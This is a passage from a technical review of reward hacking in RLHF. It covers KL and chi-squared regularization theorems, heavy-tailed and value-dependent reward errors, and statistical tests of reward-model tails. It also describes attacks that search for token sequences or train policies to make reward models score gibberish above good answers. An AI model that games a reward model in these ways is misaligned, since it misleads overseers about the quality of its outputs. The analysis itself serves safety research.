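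*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) studies a different source of error, a reward model that is wrong because it was trained on too few human comparisons. It assumes that true rewards are bounded. If rewards range from 0 to R, the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β can make an output up to about e^(R/β) times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Under the paper's penalty, which adds chi-squared and KL divergence, the limit is 1 + R/β, up to a constant. For R/β = 20, the limits are roughly 500 million and 21. A KL-penalized policy can therefore exploit rare errors heavily even when rewards are bounded.

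They apply the idea to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method replaces the log w in DPO's training objective with w + log w. The chi-squared divergence provides the protection, but they keep the KL term because chi-squared alone can reduce an output's probability to zero, which breaks the derivation that lets DPO skip the reward model.

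One example from Huang and colleagues has a safe answer with reward 1/2, which the base policy gives half the time, and two rare answers with rewards 1 and 0. Each rare answer has probability 1/(2N), where N is the number of human comparisons. There is a good chance that neither appears in the data, so the fitted rewards may swap them. If they do, with N = 10,000 and β = 0.01, DPO gives the bad answer almost every time, while the modified method gives it about 0.2% of the time. A stronger KL penalty also works in this case. At β = 0.1, DPO gives the bad answer only 1.5% of the time. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate example to show that DPO can fail at every β.

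The paper's main theorem shows that, with a suitable β, the trained policy's true reward falls short of any other policy's by at most order √((1 + χ²)/N), where χ² is the other policy's divergence from the base policy. The constants grow exponentially with the range of rewards. The theorem assumes that a standard model of human choice is correct and that the class of policies includes the best penalized one.

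This guarantee is about true value, but it depends on the reward model's errors shrinking, on average over the base policy's outputs, as N grows. Huang and colleagues show that chi-squared divergence controls how much of this accuracy carries over to a new policy. Their theorem doesn't apply to a reward model with heavy-tailed error that more data doesn't remove.

### An experiment with artificially heavy tails

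Zhang and colleagues tested Rényi penalties on a reward model whose scores they transformed to have heavier tails. They trained the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several outputs for the same prompt. The proxy score came from a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the gold reward came from a stronger model with 1.7 billion. They standardized the proxy scores, then raised the absolute values to a power of 1, 6, 8 or 10 and kept the signs. Training ran for up to 1,500 steps at β = 1, with Rényi orders from 1 (equivalent to KL) to 10.

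KL training caused no clear separation between proxy and gold reward with the original scores. With the higher powers, the proxy score kept rising under KL while the gold reward rose and then collapsed. Under penalties of orders 2 to 10, the gold reward rose and leveled off. The same contrast appeared when a policy was trained to exploit a reward model with strange token sequences.

Raising scores to a power doesn't change their order, so it creates no new mistakes about which of two outputs is better, and best-of-n sampling would select the same outputs before and after. It does change how strongly the differences between scores influence the optimizer. At the eighth power, scores of 0.5, 1 and 2 become 0.004, 1 and 256. If GRPO used these scores directly, a KL penalty at β = 1 would be almost irrelevant, because always producing an output with a base probability of e^-250 would incur a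 penalty of 250, less than a score of 256. In that case, the collapse might show only that the penalty was far too weak. Zhang and colleagues held β at 1 throughout, so they didn't test whether a stronger KL penalty would also have prevented it.

Standard GRPO subtracts the average score of the outputs to a prompt and divides by their standard deviation. With the four outputs per prompt used here, no normalized score can then exceed √3, or 1.73, however extreme the original score is. For example, scores of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 normalize to -1.34, -0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If they are first raised to the eighth power, they normalize to -0.66, -0.65, -0.42 and 1.72. Training would then reward the best output in each group and treat the others as almost equally bad, but the normalized rewards would have no heavy tail. Zhang and colleagues describe a group-relative reward signal without specifying whether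 they divided by the standard deviation. If they did, the collapse under KL has a different cause from the one in the theorems.

The trained objective also subtracts a Rényi penalty, whereas Theorem 5.2 concerns a fixed divergence. If the scores were truly heavy-tailed, the penalized objective would have no best policy for any Rényi order, so the theorem can't explain why the gold reward leveled off.

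Part of their evidence for the heavier tails concerns the lower tail, but reward hacking depends on the upper one. They report that the average of e^(-0.4U) became about 3 million times as large after the eighth-power transformation. That average is sensitive to very low scores, which the transformation also stretches. Their plots do show that both tails became heavier than those of a normal distribution.

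A second check added random noise with a heavy right tail to each score. The gold reward again rose and leveled off, but the listed runs use only orders 2 to 10, so they provide no comparison with KL. Because the noise has a mean of zero, it leaves each output's expected score unchanged. If the next scoring draws new noise, the policy can't learn to get a large error again by repeating an output. In the theorems, an output with a huge error keeps that error every time the policy produces it.

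## When the error depends on the true value

Three of the six theorems in *Catastrophic Goodhart* hold however the error X is related to the true value V. Two of them construct high-scoring policies with almost no KL divergence, and the third limits gains in a light-tailed V. The other three theorems, two about selecting above a threshold and one showing an unlimited true gain under a KL penalty, require X and V to be independent. Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate this assumption. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also assume independence in every theorem except their last.

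Without independence, the density of true value among options that score at least t is proportional to

p(v) · P(X ≥ t - v | V = v).

A higher V still lets an option pass with a smaller error, but it can now also make large errors rarer. If the second effect is stronger, better options are less likely to pass.

### Measuring the best options accurately

An error that averages zero and is light-tailed at every value of V is not a sufficient substitute for independence. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which V is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between -1 and 1, and zero otherwise. A funding agency with this proxy would make large errors on ordinary applicants and none on exceptional ones.

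An exceptional applicant passes a threshold of 10 only if V is at least 10, which has a probability of about 10^-23. An ordinary applicant needs an error of about 10, or five standard deviations, and roughly four applicants in ten million are ordinary and pass. Almost everyone who passes is therefore ordinary. Among ordinary applicants, one with V = 1 is 12 times as likely to pass as one with V = 0, and at a threshold of 100 this ratio is about 60 billion. The average V of those selected therefore tends to 1, the top of the ordinary range, as the threshold rises. The paper mistakenly gives the limit as 0, but the counterexample still works because the gain no longer grows without limit.

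| Threshold | Average V, independent error of variance 4 | Average V, error only for ordinary applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.96 |

The second proxy is better by the usual standards. Its error is never more variable than the first's, its correlation with V is 0.52 instead of 0.45, and it gives better results at a threshold of 1. It does worse at high thresholds because the agency was relying on errors that favored good applicants. With the independent error, a typical applicant who scores 10 has V = 2 and an error of 8. Once the agency measures that applicant accurately, the applicant scores 2 and fails.

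A KL penalty doesn't help. At β = 0.1, the best policy has an average V of 10 with the independent error and 0.89 with the dependent one.

The outcome also depends on how large ordinary applicants' errors are. If the standard deviation of those errors were below 1 instead of 2, applicants would eventually pass more often because of a very high V than because of a very large error, and the gain would again be unlimited.

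### Jointly normal value and error

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Adrien Majka and El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi set out to analyze Goodhart's law without assuming independence. Their simplest case has V and X jointly normal with mean 0. Let a be the variance of V, b the variance of X and c their covariance. For a high threshold m, the average V of the selected options is approximately

m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

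The fraction is the covariance of V and U divided by the variance of U, which is the slope of the regression line for predicting V from U. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the variance of V, a, is larger than the variance of the error, b. This guarantees a positive slope, because the covariance of V and the error can't be lower than -√(ab), which is above -a.

Without that condition, selection can lower the average V without limit. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = -1.5, the slope is -0.25, so a threshold of 100 gives an average V of about -25. This happens even though V and the error are both normal, with tails lighter than exponential. If the error were independent of V, selection could never push the average V below its starting point, whatever the error's tail.

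However, a modest sample would reveal that higher scores on this proxy tend to go with lower V, since their correlation across the whole population is -0.35. Laidlaw and colleagues make a similar point about using the negative of the true reward as a proxy. Optimizing it lowers true reward, but they wouldn't call that reward hacking because it was never a reasonable proxy.

When V and X are jointly normal, the best estimate of V is a linear function of the score, so a proxy that is helpful at low scores remains helpful at high ones. The requirement that V have the larger variance is therefore stricter than necessary. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = -0.9, the error has four times the variance of V and tends to be higher for worse options, but the slope is still positive, at 0.03. Dependence can also raise the slope, which is 0.29 when c = 1, compared with 0.2 for an independent error with the same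 variance.

### Large errors on bad options

Harm that doesn't show up in ordinary samples requires a relationship that changes at high scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which V is exponentially distributed, so it can't be negative, and the error has minimum η and a power-law density that falls like x^-b. As the threshold m rises, the average V of the selected options falls toward zero like (η/m)^(b-1).

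In the simplest dependence with this rate, options with lower V have larger errors, so the worst option has the largest error. Suppose V has mean 1, η = 1 and b = 4.

| Threshold m | Average V of those selected |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 0.001 |
| 30 | 0.00002 |

At a threshold of 5, most of the options that pass have a high V and an error near 1. An exponential V rarely gets much higher, but a power-law error often does. By a threshold of 20, almost every option that passes does so because of a huge error, and the options with huge errors are the ones with the lowest V. If V and the error were independent, the average V of the options that pass would return to 1 instead.

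At a given high threshold, a lighter error tail makes the result worse. At a threshold of 30, the average V is 0.0006 with b = 3 and about a thirtieth of that with b = 4, because errors above 30 belong to the worst 1 in 900 options when b is 3 and to the worst 1 in 27,000 when b is 4. The difference disappears when selection is equally strict. Choosing the top one in a million gives an average V of about 0.0000005 in both cases, since it selects the worst one in a million.

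El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a case with a less obvious dependence and no limit to the harm. In their Theorem 6, V is never positive, and -V is exponential with mean 1. At every value of V, the error has mean 0 and the same variance ε². Only its tail changes. The probability of an error above x falls like x raised to the power

-(3 + 1/(1 - v)).

The exponent is -4 for the best options, where v = 0, and -3.5 at v = -1. It approaches -3 as v goes to minus infinity. Half of the probability at each v goes to a single negative error to keep the mean at zero, and the scale is adjusted to keep the variance fixed.

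At a threshold of a million, an option with V = -1 is roughly 1,000 times as likely to pass as one with V = 0. Options with lower V are even more likely to pass, but rarer. For a high threshold m, these two effects balance at about V = 1 - √(ln m), so the options that pass cluster there. As m grows, this value goes to minus infinity, and so does the average V of the options that pass.

A designer who checked the mean and variance of the error at every level of quality would find nothing wrong. But the harm grows extremely slowly as the threshold rises. With ε = 1, the average V is -1 with no selection, -1.9 at a threshold of 100, -3.5 at a million and -5.0 at 10^12. Only about one option in 80 million passes even the threshold of 100. The theorem proves that unlimited harm is possible, but its example would do little damage in any feasible search.

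As El-Mhamdi and Hoang observe, very strong selection favors the values of V at which the error has the heaviest tail. If those values are high, selection can raise the average V even when the error is heavy-tailed. For example, suppose V is standard normal and the error is zero unless V is above 2, where it has a Pareto distribution. As the threshold rises, the average V among the selected items tends to about 2.4. When the error depends on V, the shape of the error's overall distribution therefore can't determine whether threshold selection succeeds.

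### Errors from a wrong model of the world

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation algorithm, where the error comes from a mistaken belief about users. In each of 100 rounds, the algorithm recommends a piece of content, represented by a number. The user is happiest when the number is close to their current taste, and says whether they would prefer a higher or lower one. Their taste drifts toward what they have already consumed. The designers test candidate algorithms on a simulated user whose taste drifts too slowly, because the simulation gives the user's original taste as much weight as 50 past recommendations, when the true figure is 5.

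The candidates differ only in how much they adjust after each answer. Across 100,000 random candidates, the simulated and true satisfaction scores had a correlation of 0.8. The highest true score was 56,539, but the candidate with the highest simulated score had a true score of 986, less than 2% of that. The same adjustment size determines both V and the error, so there is no independent noise in this example. The authors call the example suggestive rather than compelling evidence.

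They describe one reason to expect this kind of dependence when an algorithm changes its surroundings. Suppose scores in a test before deployment never get very high, but an algorithm can do enormous harm once deployed, for example by making users addicted. Since X = U - V, the error can then be huge only if V is hugely negative, so a heavy tail of errors is a heavy tail of disasters. They call this argument speculative and acknowledge that their theorems for independent errors don't cover it. The argument also doesn't show whether the disastrous algorithms get the highest test scores, and selection is harmful only if they do.

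### Is independent noise the wrong picture?

Several readers of Thomas and Kwa's original posts objected that the independence assumption misses the main reason proxies fail. People choose a proxy because it works in familiar situations, but in unfamiliar ones it may be unrelated to V or inversely related to it. One reviewer gave the example of smiling faces, which are a good sign of happy people until there are far more lifelike imitations of people than real ones. Similarly, an expert may judge research proposals well until one comes from someone with a superhuman ability to manipulate readers.

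A small example shows how serious this objection is. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 outputs are ordinary, with a standard normal V that the reward model scores exactly. The other output is manipulative. Its score is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and its V is minus the score. The correlation between score and V is 0.99, and all the tails are lighter than exponential.

| Threshold | Share of outputs selected | Manipulative share of those selected | Average V |
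|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.7% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.14% | 5% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 1 in 18,000 | 42% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 in 150,000 | 96% | -5.2 |

Someone who read 100 outputs would probably not see a manipulative one. Selection works well up to a threshold of about 3, then fails abruptly, and the average V falls without limit. Unlike the harm in Theorem 6, this harm begins at a level of selection that best-of-n sampling could reach.

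Another critic objected to writing the score U as V + X, because this suggests that the score always contains some of V and that the error X only blurs it. If U and V are independent and have equal variances, the error U - V has a correlation of -0.71 with V. Selecting for high scores then leaves the average V unchanged at every threshold, even when the error has no heavy tail.

Thomas and Kwa agree that independence is a very strong assumption, and they think failures in unfamiliar situations are probably more important overall. They chose to study independent errors because earlier work had already shown that optimizing one goal can damage another. Their theorem for heavy-tailed errors shows that strong optimization can fail even without such a conflict between goals.

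They also think that independence is sometimes a fair approximation. An overseer rating plans may respond both to features that make a plan good and to features that are merely persuasive, such as sophisticated vocabulary or an optimistic tone. If the two kinds of feature vary independently and their effects add up, the error is independent of V. One critic replied that any theorem of this kind still needs a realistic situation in which its assumptions hold. The overseer example is a plausible candidate at ordinary levels of quality, but a system that finds it easier to persuade than to do good work would tend to produce outputs whose persuasiveness and quality are negatively related.

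The objection weakens the reassuring theorems more than the alarming ones. Light-tailed errors in a reward model don't guarantee a good result, since the manipulative outputs above have light-tailed errors too. Kwa and colleagues themselves suggest that dependence between error and true value explains why true value falls in some experiments despite apparently light-tailed rewards. Their result about heavy-tailed scores and a KL penalty doesn't assume independence, so the objection doesn't affect it.

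### Weaker conditions

Nobody has found a simple replacement for independence that still guarantees unlimited gains. The most useful weaker condition so far comes from Laidlaw and colleagues, who require the proxy and the true reward to be positively correlated under the base policy. They argue that this matches how designers choose proxies. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two go together when people drive normally. Their condition allows the proxy to be arbitrarily wrong in situations that the base policy rarely or never reaches. Some earlier definitions were much stricter. One capped the error everywhere, and another allowed only proxies equivalent to the true reward up to scaling.

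Their chi-squared bound guarantees much less than an unlimited gain. In the example with manipulative outputs, it guarantees a gain of 1.6 at a threshold of 2, where the actual gain is 2.3. By a threshold of 3 it guarantees nothing, although the actual gain is 2.9. A developer who stopped when the guarantee ran out would give up some possible gain but avoid the collapse at higher thresholds. To calculate the guarantee, the developer needs a good estimate of the correlation, which rare outputs with large errors can greatly affect. A sample with no manipulative outputs would give an estimated correlation of 1, and the theorem would then appear to guarantee a gain at any threshold.

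Maier and colleagues doubt that developers can find the breaking point in advance, because a finite set of training data is consistent with many rules, some of which fail elsewhere. For example, a vision model trained on natural photographs may learn to recognize insects partly by the leaves behind them. This supports the critics' view that errors appear when features that usually occur together no longer do. It also fits the manipulative example, where the breaking point depends on outputs that are too rare to study easily. If those outputs were a thousand times rarer, the threshold at which they make up half of the selection would rise only from about 4.1 to 5.9.

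They conclude that developers need a limit on how strongly they optimize general-purpose systems. The breaking point is hard to find, which supports some such limit but doesn't establish their further claim that harmful optimization is the plausible default. The examples with a positive covariance and with large errors on good options show that dependence can also help the designer. Whether it does varies by proxy, so we can't tell from the general theorems alone.

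*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) measures the quality of a proxy by how many bits of information it carries about the true reward function, instead of dividing the proxy into value and error. Under its own assumptions, which include no condition on tails, it proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing the expected proxy reward will cause a catastrophe unless the number of bits is astronomically large.

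The paper also includes a more hopeful theorem, called Goldilocks' Law. For any positive number of bits, there is a proxy within that limit that lets an agent with sufficiently constrained capabilities improve on the present state of affairs. The theorem assumes that some of the policies an agent might choose without any information about the true reward are better than others, so even a little information can help to choose among them. A designer would still have to find a suitable proxy and the right degree of constraint.

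## Measuring the tails of reward models

The theorems describe what would happen under each kind of tail, so Kwa and colleagues tested which kind real reward models have. They used a small OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha, both of which had performed reasonably well on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. They concluded that open reward models seem to be light-tailed, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the error is light-tailed too.

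### Random tokens and model-written text

They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 uniformly random tokens with each model. (The paper's text names Llama 7B-chat as the second scorer, but the plots are labeled Starling.) They also had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, each starting from five random tokens, and scored these with Starling. The second sample is more relevant because the theorems concern the tail under the base policy, which in RLHF is a trained language model rather than a source of random tokens.

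They examined the scores with histograms and probability plots. A probability plot, or Q–Q plot, sorts the scores and plots each one against the value a reference distribution would give at the same rank. If the scores follow the reference distribution, the points form a straight line. When the reference is exponential, the points at the upper end curve upward more and more steeply if the tail is heavy, and bend down if the tail is lighter than exponential.

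Pythia's scores for random tokens were approximately normal. Starling's scores for Llama's texts were also approximately normal, apart from some left skew, and their exponential plot bent down. Starling's scores for random tokens had a slight right skew and heavier tails than a normal distribution. Their exponential plot, which had an outlier, was consistent with either light or heavy tails.

One outlier is weak evidence of a heavy tail. The highest of 30,000 draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1 is typically about 10.7, but one in 40 such samples has a maximum above 14. Neighboring points on the plot also move together, because a chance gap between two sorted scores raises every point above it, so a single gap can produce a run of high points at the end.

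### The Hill estimator

Kwa and colleagues also used an estimator that Bruce Hill published in 1975. If scores have a Pareto tail with exponent α, the log of the ratio between a score and a threshold below it averages 1/α. The Hill estimator takes the k highest scores and uses the next one down as the threshold:

H = (1/k) · Σ log(x₍ᵢ₎ / x₍ₖ₊₁₎),

where x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th highest score. Suppose the five highest scores are 40, 20, 16, 12 and 10, and k = 4. The ratios to 10 are 4, 2, 1.6 and 1.2, and their logs are 1.39, 0.69, 0.47 and 0.18. The average is 0.68, so the estimate of α is about 1.5. The standard error of H is roughly H/√k, or 0.34 here, so four scores say little. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, describe the trade-off in choosing k: a small k gives a noisy estimate, and a large one includes scores from the body of the distribution, where the Pareto formula doesn't hold.

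The estimate also depends on where zero is on the scale. If we add 100 to every score in the example, H falls to 0.10 and the estimate of α rises to 10, even though the differences between scores stay the same. This is awkward for reward models, because developers usually train them on comparisons between outputs, which determine only differences in score.

The formula also produces a number when the tail is not a power law. *SHIFT* (2026) reports estimates of α between 9 and 10 for simulated data with Gaussian jumps, and interprets them only as a sign that the tail is very light. Statisticians therefore plot H against k and look for a range where H stays constant. But even for some power laws, these plots are so erratic that statisticians call them "Hill horror plots" (*Adaptive tail index estimation*, 2025).

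The table gives the approximate average of H for four distributions. In a sample of 30,000, the columns correspond to k = 3,000, 300 and 30.

| Distribution | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Lognormal, log has standard deviation 1/2 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Standard normal | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

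The lognormal is heavy-tailed and the exponential is not, but at k = 30 the standard error is about 0.025, so their estimates are indistinguishable.

For Starling's scores on Llama's texts, H never settled on a stable value, so it gave no evidence of a heavy tail. On random tokens, H appeared to be about 0.20 over part of the plot and fluctuated elsewhere. Taken literally, this means a Pareto tail with α = 5, which is heavy enough for a policy to get an unlimited score with almost no KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues judged the plot consistent with a light tail. The table supports their judgment, since an exponential distribution gives similar values, but a heavy tail could give them too.

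### Excesses over a threshold

The mean excess at a threshold is the average amount by which the scores above the threshold exceed it. As the threshold rises, the mean excess stays constant for an exponential tail, shrinks for a normal one and grows for a Pareto one, as with the errors under threshold selection. Unlike the Hill estimate, a mean-excess plot keeps its shape when we add a constant to every score.

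A mean excess plot can rise even when the tails are light. Suppose 99% of scores are standard normal and the other 1% are normal with a standard deviation of 3. The mean excess rises from 0.5 at a threshold of 2 to 1.4 at a threshold of 4, because a growing share of the scores above the threshold come from the wider group. It falls after that, but a sample of 30,000 would have only about 28 scores above 4 and seven above 6. These are too few to show the decline.

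Peaks-over-threshold fitting uses the whole distribution of the excesses. For a wide class of distributions, the probability that a score above a high threshold exceeds it by more than y is approximately

(1 + ξy/s)^(-1/ξ),

where s sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ means a power law with α = 1/ξ, and a negative ξ means that scores have an upper limit. At ξ = 0, the formula becomes the exponential e^(-y/s). The normal distribution has ξ = 0, but so do the lognormal and the stretched exponential, which are heavy-tailed. An estimate of zero is therefore evidence against a power law, but it doesn't rule out the heavy tails that the theorems cover.

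Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tried this method on toxicity scores for text from four language models and found three ways to get a false result. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the two estimates were 0.907 and 0.916. The pilot had passed a goodness-of-fit test, but it had only 100 scores above its threshold. By Zhou's formula, detecting a difference of 0.1 in ξ takes at least 1,570 scores above the threshold in each sample.

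Zhou also compared the models at five thresholds. Two models appeared to differ at one threshold, but their estimates at neighboring thresholds were too unstable to support that difference.

The remaining problem came from the classifier's scores, which are probabilities. Using the top 5% of scores, Zhou estimated ξ at 0.9 to 1.2 for the four models, which would mean very heavy tails. Zhou then converted each probability p to log-odds, log(p/(1 - p)), refitted to the top 1%, and got estimates between -0.18 and 0. Zhou concludes that the tails are light and that the first estimates were an artifact of scores piling up near 1.

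The change of scale alone could explain much of the difference. Most of these probabilities are far below 1, where the log-odds are almost equal to log p, and the log of a Pareto-distributed quantity is exponentially distributed. Converting to log-odds would therefore remove a power-law tail even if no score came near 1. Whether a tail is heavy depends on the scale, and RLHF maximizes the average reward, so the scale that matters is the one used for that reward.

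Zhou points out that Kwa and colleagues used raw rewards with no fixed upper limit, so a pile-up at a ceiling doesn't affect their results. But they didn't fit the formula above or check whether the estimates were stable across thresholds.

### Outputs too rare to sample

A sample of 30,000 scores typically includes events with a probability of about one in 30,000, but even a perfect analysis of it would reveal nothing about much rarer outputs. A policy that produces only a one-in-30,000 event has a KL divergence of log(30,000), or 10.3 nats. For Llama's 16,000 texts, the equivalent figure is 9.7 nats. A policy trained to a larger divergence can concentrate on outputs that the sample almost certainly missed.

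Rare outputs can matter at small divergences too. Suppose scores are standard normal, except that one output in ten million scores 1,000. Finding one of these outputs takes ten million draws on average, so a sample of 30,000 would miss them 99.7% of the time, and every plot would then look normal. But a policy that produced them 1% of the time would gain 10 points of average score at a divergence of about 0.1 nats.

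A language model's reward scores are bounded, so strictly speaking they cannot be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call a bounded distribution "effectively heavy-tailed" if its values get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

One way to judge what is sufficiently large is by how many nats it takes to raise the average score by one point. If scores above t have probability q and t is far above the average, raising the average by occasionally producing such scores takes at most about log(1/q)/t nats per point. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, this rate is one nat per point at every t. For the Pareto tail x^-3 cut off at 1,000,000, it falls to about 0.00004 near the cutoff, which is why the best policy with a budget of 5 nats used nearly all of it there. Under the strict definition, a tail is heavy if the rate approaches zero as t grows without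 limit. In practice, it matters whether the rate becomes very low at scores the optimizer can find.

### Searching for high scores

Because sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. They used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a faster version of a method for finding text that gets past a chatbot's safeguards. They ran it for 1,000 iterations on sequences of 133 tokens, using Starling's gradients to propose replacements for individual tokens.

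The best sequence scored 2.24, and its log probability under Llama was about -1,340. A policy that matched Llama 99% of the time and wrote this sequence the other 1% would have a KL divergence of about

0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.70) = 13.35 nats.

The policy's average reward would rise by only about 0.026. (The paper prints this gain as 0.01 × (2.2377 - 0.3329), which equals 0.019, but 0.026 is correct if Llama's average reward was -0.3329.) A policy with the same divergence could instead write nothing but the best 1.6 in a million of Llama's texts. If Starling's scores are normally distributed, those texts score at least 4.7 standard deviations above the average.

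This sequence is a poor way to raise the reward, because it takes about 520 nats per point. But the calculation overstates how hard it is to exploit the reward model, because any exact text is improbable. If Llama's ordinary writing averages 2 nats per token, a typical text of 133 tokens has a log probability of -266, and reproducing that exact text 1% of the time would take 2.6 nats. The policies in the theorems make every text above a threshold more common, so the divergence they need depends on the combined probability of those texts, and a single sequence gives only an upper limit on it.

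The search also maximized reward without accounting for probability. The sequence it found averages 10.1 nats per token, only slightly below the 10.4 nats of a uniform guess among Llama's 32,000 tokens. A search that balanced reward against log probability would test the theorem more directly. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that stronger search methods might find rewards heavy-tailed enough to matter. Zhang and colleagues also describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, but saw heavier tails when they trained a policy to attack one.

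### From the score's tail to the error's tail

These tests all measure the score U, but most of the theorems make assumptions about the error X. Kwa and colleagues take a light-tailed score as a strong indication that the error is also light-tailed. The exception they mention is that V and X could both be heavy-tailed but cancel out in the score, which they don't expect in practice.

We can work out when the inference is valid. Since X = U - V, an error above x requires either a score above x/2 or a true value below -x/2. So

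P(X > x) ≤ P(U > x/2) + P(V < -x/2).

If U has a light right tail and V has a light left tail, the error has a light right tail, no matter how U and V are related.

If V and X are independent, we don't even need the condition on V. Choose a number a large enough that V is above -a at least half the time. Whenever X exceeds x + a and V is above -a, the score exceeds x, so

P(X > x + a) ≤ 2 · P(U > x).

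A light-tailed score then always implies a light-tailed error.

The inference can fail if the base policy occasionally writes something enormously harmful and the reward model gives it an ordinary score. The score is then light-tailed, but the error has the same heavy tail as the harm. This seems more plausible than an accidental cancellation, since a reward model may have been trained on few examples of such text. But optimization makes such texts more common only if they score above average.

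The score is the right thing to measure for the theorem about KL penalties, because if U is light-tailed, no policy can get an unlimited average score with vanishing divergence, whatever the error is like. But the theorems that guarantee large gains also require the error to be independent of V, which a histogram of scores can't show. These tests also don't measure how large the error is, so a reward model whose scores were normally distributed but unrelated to quality would pass all of them.

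### Scores for one prompt at a time

Llama's texts in the Starling experiment weren't all responses to the same prompt, whereas RLHF and best-of-n sampling compare responses to the same prompt. Pooling different prompts can make the tails look heavier than they are for any single prompt, because a mixture of normal distributions with different spreads has heavier tails than a normal distribution. Pooling can also hide a few prompts with unusually heavy tails.

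Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, took two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem, had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct complete each one 5,000 times, and scored the results with Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer reward model. The log density of each sample's upper tail closely followed a parabola, as a normal distribution's would, although the rest of the distribution was irregular. The paper reports similar patterns for other prompts and models. A sample of 5,000 reaches only about 8.5 nats into the tail, less far than the Starling samples.

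*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested whether a gold reward model's scores were normally distributed, using 8,192 responses to each of four prompts. The scores departed from a normal distribution even after adjusting for each prompt's mean and variance. This does not show that the tails are heavy, because many light-tailed distributions would also fail the test.

Hsu and colleagues applied a Hill estimator to the rewards of 1,024 responses for each of 500 prompts and reported tails ranging from light to heavy. They rescaled the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and measured how densely they crowd near 1, so a heavy tail here means that many responses score close to the maximum. Scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a heavier tail than scores that rarely come near 1. The results show that prompts differ a great deal, but they are not evidence of heavy-tailed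 reward in the sense of the theorems.

### Comparing scores with correct answers

Researchers can measure the error directly on problems with checkable answers. If V is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, the score and the error never differ by more than 1, so they have the same kind of tail. This leaves open how the error depends on V.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, studied this by separating the scores of correct and incorrect responses. Best-of-n sampling succeeds when the highest-scoring correct response beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose both groups have normal scores, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w for correct and wrong answers. The highest of n normal draws is roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. If correct answers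 have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger spread, the best wrong answer catches up at about

n = exp((μ_c - μ_w)² / (2(σ_w - σ_c)²)).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, this point is at about 7 draws. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25, it is at about 3,000. Accuracy eventually falls to zero as n grows past this point, even though every tail is lighter than exponential.

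Yano and colleagues report that their experiments on synthetic data and real reward model scores are consistent with this theory. When wrong answers have the larger spread, the error depends on the true value, so the favorable theorems don't apply. In that case, finding that U is light-tailed would settle the question about X's tail but give no assurance that selection works.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) measures true value by rank instead of estimating tails. It ranks the responses to each prompt by score and estimates the average true value at each rank, pooling across prompts. Because best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, these averages determine the average true value of the response it selects, for any n up to the number of responses per prompt.

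Pooling ranks across prompts makes the method efficient. Suppose only 20% of responses ranked in the top one in 1,000 are correct, compared with 60% of the rest. Sampling 1,000 responses to one prompt would give a single response in that top group, but doing the same for 1,000 prompts would give 1,000, enough to estimate the 20% figure to within a few percentage points. The curve would also show accuracy falling from nearly 60% with 10 draws to about 35% with 1,000.

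The same curve can't predict the outcome of RLHF with a KL penalty, because exponential tilting depends on the distances between scores as well as their order, and training may reach outputs rarer than any in the sample.

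## Gibberish inputs that reward models score highly

A reward model scores any sequence of tokens, including sequences that nobody would write. The 2024 search on Starling found one such sequence with a fairly high score, but it was far too improbable to be an efficient way of raising the reward. In 2026, a different kind of search found nonsense that scores well above good answers.

### Nonsense that outscores GPT-5

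*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026; originally titled *Beyond Semantic Manipulation*) used reinforcement learning without a KL penalty to train language models to get high scores from a reward model. Ordinary RLHF converts the policy's tokens to text before passing them to the reward model. The study skipped that step, so the reward model received scrambled tokens and nothing in the training favored readable output.

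The attack targeted two reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one built on Llama 3.1 8B and the other on Qwen3 8B. The Llama-based model ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports scores of 97.0 on easy comparisons and 86.5 on hard ones in the developers' own tests. The attack used 100 test prompts, with eight outputs for each, and GPT-5's answers as the reference. Its two variants scrambled the tokens differently.

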